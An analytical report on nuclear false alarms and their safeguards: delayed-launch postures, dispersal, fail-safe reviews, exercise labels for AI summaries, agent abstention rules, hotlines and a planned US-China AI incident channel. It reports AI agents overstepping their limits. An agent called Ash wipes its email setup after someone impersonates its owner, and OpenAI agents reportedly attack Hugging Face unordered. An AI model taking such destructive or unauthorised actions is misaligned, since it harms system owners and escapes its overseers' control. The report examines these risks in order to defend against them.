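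More speculatively, a real disruption could change how traders interpret the alarm. A program that tracked aircraft and ships might count diverted flights as independent confirmation of an attack, even though the same false alert had caused the diversions. Denials would also be less convincing. In 2013 the president's spokesman could say that he had just been with Obama and that Obama was fine. A government that withdrew a missile alert while its airports were still closed would have a harder time persuading anyone to buy.

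## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

A correction works best when it comes before anyone has done something irreversible. Most safeguards against false alarms therefore either give people more time before that point or make the early steps easier to undo. These safeguards usually slow the response to a real threat, and some create new dangers.

### More time to decide

The simplest way to give a president more time is to abandon launch on warning and wait until weapons explode before retaliating. This rule guards against false alarms whatever their cause, including those that appear on two kinds of sensor, although a frightened leader could still break it.

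Lower alert levels would make the rule harder to break. Crews could store warheads away from their missiles, or lock a safety switch in each silo so that someone had to go there before the missile could fire. A launch would then take hours or days. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this adds little delay because crews can reload the old targets within minutes.

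In a crisis, each side would want to put its missiles back on alert before the other did, and might see the other's crews heading for the silos. Lower alert levels therefore reduce the danger in calm periods but could increase it in tense ones. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, ruling out launches during calm periods halved the yearly risk, so lower alert levels could cut it by at most half if both sides went back on alert in every crisis.

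Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, prefer "decide-under-attack", a posture proposed by James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to attack after a delay, and could change or cancel the order during the delay. If the president died or lost contact, the order would stand. The president would still have only about 25 minutes before the missiles landed, but could correct a mistake afterwards.

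The weakness of a delayed order is that the attack goes ahead unless someone cancels it. This makes it fail-deadly, like Perimeter, because losing contact with the president after a false alarm leads to a launch. The single-sensor crisis alarm in the earlier example was false 81% of the time. If the president answered it with a delayed order, and the cancellation had a 1% chance of not getting through, a mistaken attack would follow about 0.8% of the time, compared with 81% for an immediate launch. But someone who faked the warning might also cut the communications, and if they managed this half of the time, the figure would rise to about 40%.

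Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that the delay helps, and that other means of communication would still work in a false alarm because no attack would have destroyed them. A stronger remedy would be to forbid crews from carrying out the order until they had evidence of a nuclear explosion.

### Would waiting expose the missiles?

The standard objection to waiting is that a country could lose its land-based missiles, and that an enemy who knew the country would wait might be tempted to strike first. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted launch on warning in 1979 because of this fear.

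The argument is weaker for the United States today. It has about 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each. If eight of its submarines are at sea, each with 20 missiles carrying four warheads apiece (roughly what public estimates suggest), they hold another 640. An attack that destroyed 300 of the land-based missiles would leave 740 of these 1,040 warheads, and one that destroyed all 400 would leave 640. Attackers usually plan on two warheads per silo, so destroying all 400 missiles would take 800 warheads.

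Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of the silo missiles survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack, because many Russian silos would already be empty. Destroying empty silos achieves little, which also weakens the case for a quick launch.

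The more serious worry is that surviving submarines might never receive an order. A delayed order addresses this better than simply promising to wait, because the president could send it before any warhead landed. It may also reduce the temptation to strike first. An attacker might try to paralyse the president by combining real missiles with hacked warning data, but Falcone and colleagues argue that this would achieve less if retaliation did not depend on an immediate decision.

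These arguments don't transfer easily to other countries. Russia keeps more of its warheads on land than the United States does, and fewer submarines at sea, so its leaders would risk more by waiting. The states that most need extra time may therefore be the least willing to take it. A change in American policy would also leave Russia's false alarms as dangerous as before.

### Steps that can be undone

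A state can also respond in stages. It might first move aircraft and mobile missiles away from their bases, which makes them harder to destroy, and prepare to fire only if the evidence of an attack gets stronger. A state is under less pressure to use its forces at once if they are likely to survive.

Strategic Air Command readied its bombers at once in 1980. To limit escalation, Falcone and colleagues suggest readying the submarines and land-based missiles first and keeping the bombers grounded if the warning is doubtful. Bombers are the easiest of these forces for an adversary to see, so this approach is less likely to frighten the other side, but it protects less well against a real attack than readying the bombers immediately.

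An adversary who sees aircraft dispersing has to guess why. Suppose its leaders put the chance of an attack at 1%. They believe the other side would always disperse its forces before attacking, but would also do so in one out of five crises in which it didn't plan to attack. Seeing the dispersal should raise their estimate to about 5%. If they expected dispersal in half of those crises, their estimate should rise only to about 2%. Regular practice therefore makes dispersal less alarming, but it also makes preparations for a real attack easier to hide and increases the chance of accidents. In 1968, a B-52 crashed near Thule, where it had been sent to help prevent a false alarm.

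Precautions also need a reliable way to end. In 1980, Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack. An order to prepare could, for example, lapse after 20 minutes unless someone renewed it. But in a real attack, the person who had to renew it might be dead or out of contact, so automatic expiry suits visible precautions in peacetime better than measures that keep a force able to retaliate.

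### Fail-safe reviews

States can also look for faults before an alarm exposes them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on nuclear and related systems. Reviewers look for ways someone could use the weapons by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority.

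The organisation wants these reviews to establish where states use AI and what weaknesses it adds. It argues that they should look beyond the launch decision, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and advice to commanders, all of which can change how a leader reads a warning. AI also casts doubt on three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgment was central to decisions, and that engineers could test the technology adequately. The false report about the Chinese ship is a reason to doubt the assumption about human judgment.

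Little is public about the American reviews. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one that ended in 1992. In its defence law for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered another review covering nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems, and the government repeated the commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The findings do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the reviewers examined AI or what changed as a result. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but a secret review does little to reassure other countries. Any review of AI may also be out of date after the next software update.

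Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging the whole system against a numerical limit on risk, such as a yearly chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million. They borrow this approach from reactor regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, and let engineers choose how to meet it.

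Saltini and Pan would use event trees, which follow one initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. In their example, an AI reports a threat that does not exist. Backup systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the original data. If both fail, staff may recommend a strike. If the AI made such a false report once a year, and backup systems, operators and leaders each missed one error in 100, the yearly risk would be one in a million. That is ten times the proposed limit, so the designers would have to remove the AI from that task or add better checks.

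The calculation is useful for comparing designs, but its result is hard to trust. It assumes that the three checks fail independently. Experience alone could show that the risk was below the limit of 1 in 10 million a year only after about 30 million years without an accident. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of inadvertent war, 0.9% a year, is 90,000 times that limit. Other states also could not easily check a figure that a government had calculated in secret. Saltini and Pan accept that reliable estimates may prove impossible, but argue that discovering this would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

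AI could also help find some faults. Agahi suggests that software could look for patterns in sensor readings that indicate failing equipment, and compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. This could quickly expose a broken sensor. But it would have missed the June 1980 fault, which occurred in a communications computer while the sensors were working, unless it also monitored the messages between command posts.

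Such a filter could also dismiss a real attack. An enemy might begin by jamming or hacking sensors, which could look like a malfunction. Falcone and colleagues warn that software trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

### Labels that survive a summary

In the case of the Chinese ship, readers could not see that a chatbot had produced the central claim. Military exercises create a similar risk. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The word "exercise" disappears along the way, and an officer sees three consistent documents, all based on the same invented strike.

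The proposed remedy is a label that stays with each claim through every summary, export and exchange between allies. It would record where the claim came from and whether it belonged to an exercise. The label should sit outside the text the model rewrites, so the model cannot drop it. If each of three summarising steps kept the label 95% of the time, about one claim in seven would arrive without it.

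The receiving system then needs a rule for unlabelled claims. Treating them as real means that a lost label can turn an exercise into a false alarm, while holding them until someone has checked them can delay a real warning. Checking first is better for reports that might lead to an attack, but air-raid warnings that only send people to shelters should probably go out at once. Labels cannot show whether a source is lying, and those that show where every claim came from may reveal secret sensors or informants.

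Software used in exercises also needs limited permissions. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends that each permission name the actions it allows, the person responsible and the time it expires. Writing "exercise only" in an AI's instructions is not enough, because a mistake or a malicious message could lead the AI to use any access it has. The systems that receive the AI's orders must therefore be set up to reject them.

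Organisers should test these barriers by removing a label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a real system. They can then record whether the error reached a person, how long it took to regain control, and whether other programs kept running after the first stopped.

Critics say that too many controls would make exercises slow and artificial. A more serious drawback appears if a real emergency starts during an exercise. On 11 September 2001, a civilian air traffic controller reported a hijacking to an American air-defence centre during an exercise, and the officer who answered asked whether the report was real or part of the exercise. The official commission on the attacks concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff were on duty. Software might take longer than two people on the telephone to establish whether an emergency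 is real, so someone needs a quick, rehearsed way to switch it from exercise to real operations.

### When an AI agent should stop and ask

An AI agent with valid permissions can still act on a false belief. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that developers encourage this by measuring how many tasks agents complete. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores well, while one that asks may get no credit. The paper cites research finding that some tests give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

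One proposed safeguard is "informed abstention", in which the agent pauses before a particular action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it.

| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the action requires | A user asks for a bonus for Sarah, without an amount or a surname | Ask for the missing details |
| Confirmation of the current situation | A web page does not show whether an earlier step worked | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
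| Approval for a serious action | A user asks how to manage a poor performer, and the agent is about to dismiss the employee | Explain the consequences and ask for explicit approval |

In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had authority to act. The balance between blocking hazardous actions and keeping the agents usable was adjustable, as with a warning sensor.

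When hazards are rare, these pauses disrupt more legitimate actions for each hazard they stop. If the same rates held in a workplace where 100 of every 10,000 actions were hazardous, the software would stop about 90 of those 100. It would also interfere with roughly 800 to 2,500 legitimate actions, or about 9 to 28 for every hazard it stopped. People who receive that many needless questions may start approving everything. Pauses therefore make most sense before actions that are hard to undo.

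Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the organisation to set approval rules for particular tools, so that the agent does not have to guess what counts as serious. Such a rule might have stopped Ash from wiping its email setup.

Anthropic takes a related approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. If Claude thinks something is badly wrong, Anthropic wants it, at least for now, to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic prefers that Claude object before starting a task, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that is completed or never started.

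Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude may lack information, such as an innocent explanation or the fact that other people are already dealing with the problem. It often cannot check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a colleague. Someone may have invented the emergency to provoke it into doing harm, as the researcher who posed as Ash's owner did. Many copies of Claude may also make the same mistake at once, and a series of steps that each seem reasonable can lead to a harmful conclusion.

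An agent that always waits will miss real emergencies, but Anthropic does not ask Claude always to wait. The constitution treats excessive caution as harmful, and Claude should point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. This fits the threshold rule described earlier, under which weak evidence can justify raising a concern but not taking drastic action.

The objection is strongest when nobody answers in time. An agent monitoring a chemical plant at night might detect a gas leak and fail to reach anyone. Its designers could authorise it in advance to close a particular valve, much as engineers allow automatic protective shutdowns, but this only works for emergencies they have foreseen. In other emergencies, a cautious agent will sometimes fail to prevent a disaster that a bolder one would have stopped. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how often agents see emergencies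 that do not exist, which nobody seems to have measured well.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Some false alarms last only because nobody can ask the other side what is happening. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the original hotline. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards it. He explained that the flights were a precaution before Soviet leaders could mistake them for an intervention in the Arab-Israeli war.

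In 1971 the two sides agreed to notify each other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988 a further agreement has required them to give at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. After suspending its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, Russia said it would continue to send these notices.

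Advance notice of a missile launch is more convincing than an explanation given during an alarm, because an attacker would also have reason to claim that a launch was an accident. If leaders thought an accident and an attack equally likely, and expected that claim after 95% of accidents and half of all attacks, receiving it would raise the chance of an accident only to about two-thirds. Radar operators can compare an advance notice with what they see, and notice of one missile would not account for hundreds.

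A launch notice still has to reach the radar operators, which did not happen in Russia in 1995. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both sides could compare warning data, but it never opened. It could have helped expose a faulty sensor in one country, though it would also have revealed some of what each side's sensors could detect.

On 19 November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Their statement contains no specific measures, so it does not yet add a safeguard.

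### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House did not say when the AI channel would start, which incidents should trigger a message or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

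The channel would address the risk that an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's infrastructure without anyone having ordered it to, and the victim thinks it is under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

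In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. Important messages could get lost among trivial ones if the threshold were low, but if it were high, the victim might notice an attack before anyone had explained it.

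The sender of a hotline message also has to know what happened. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but the company says it did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Until then, it could not have explained the attack. An early message with only the words "we are investigating" might still have helped, provided the other side believed it.

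By the end of November, no one had publicly reported that the channel was operating. On 11 November, Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries were still creating it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later, and Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

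Even a finished channel would help only if both sides used it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may stay silent because it is angry or because it does not yet know what to say, and during an alarm the other side could easily mistake that silence for guilt. Trump and Xi could agree on who must answer, and how quickly, at their next meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) places that meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
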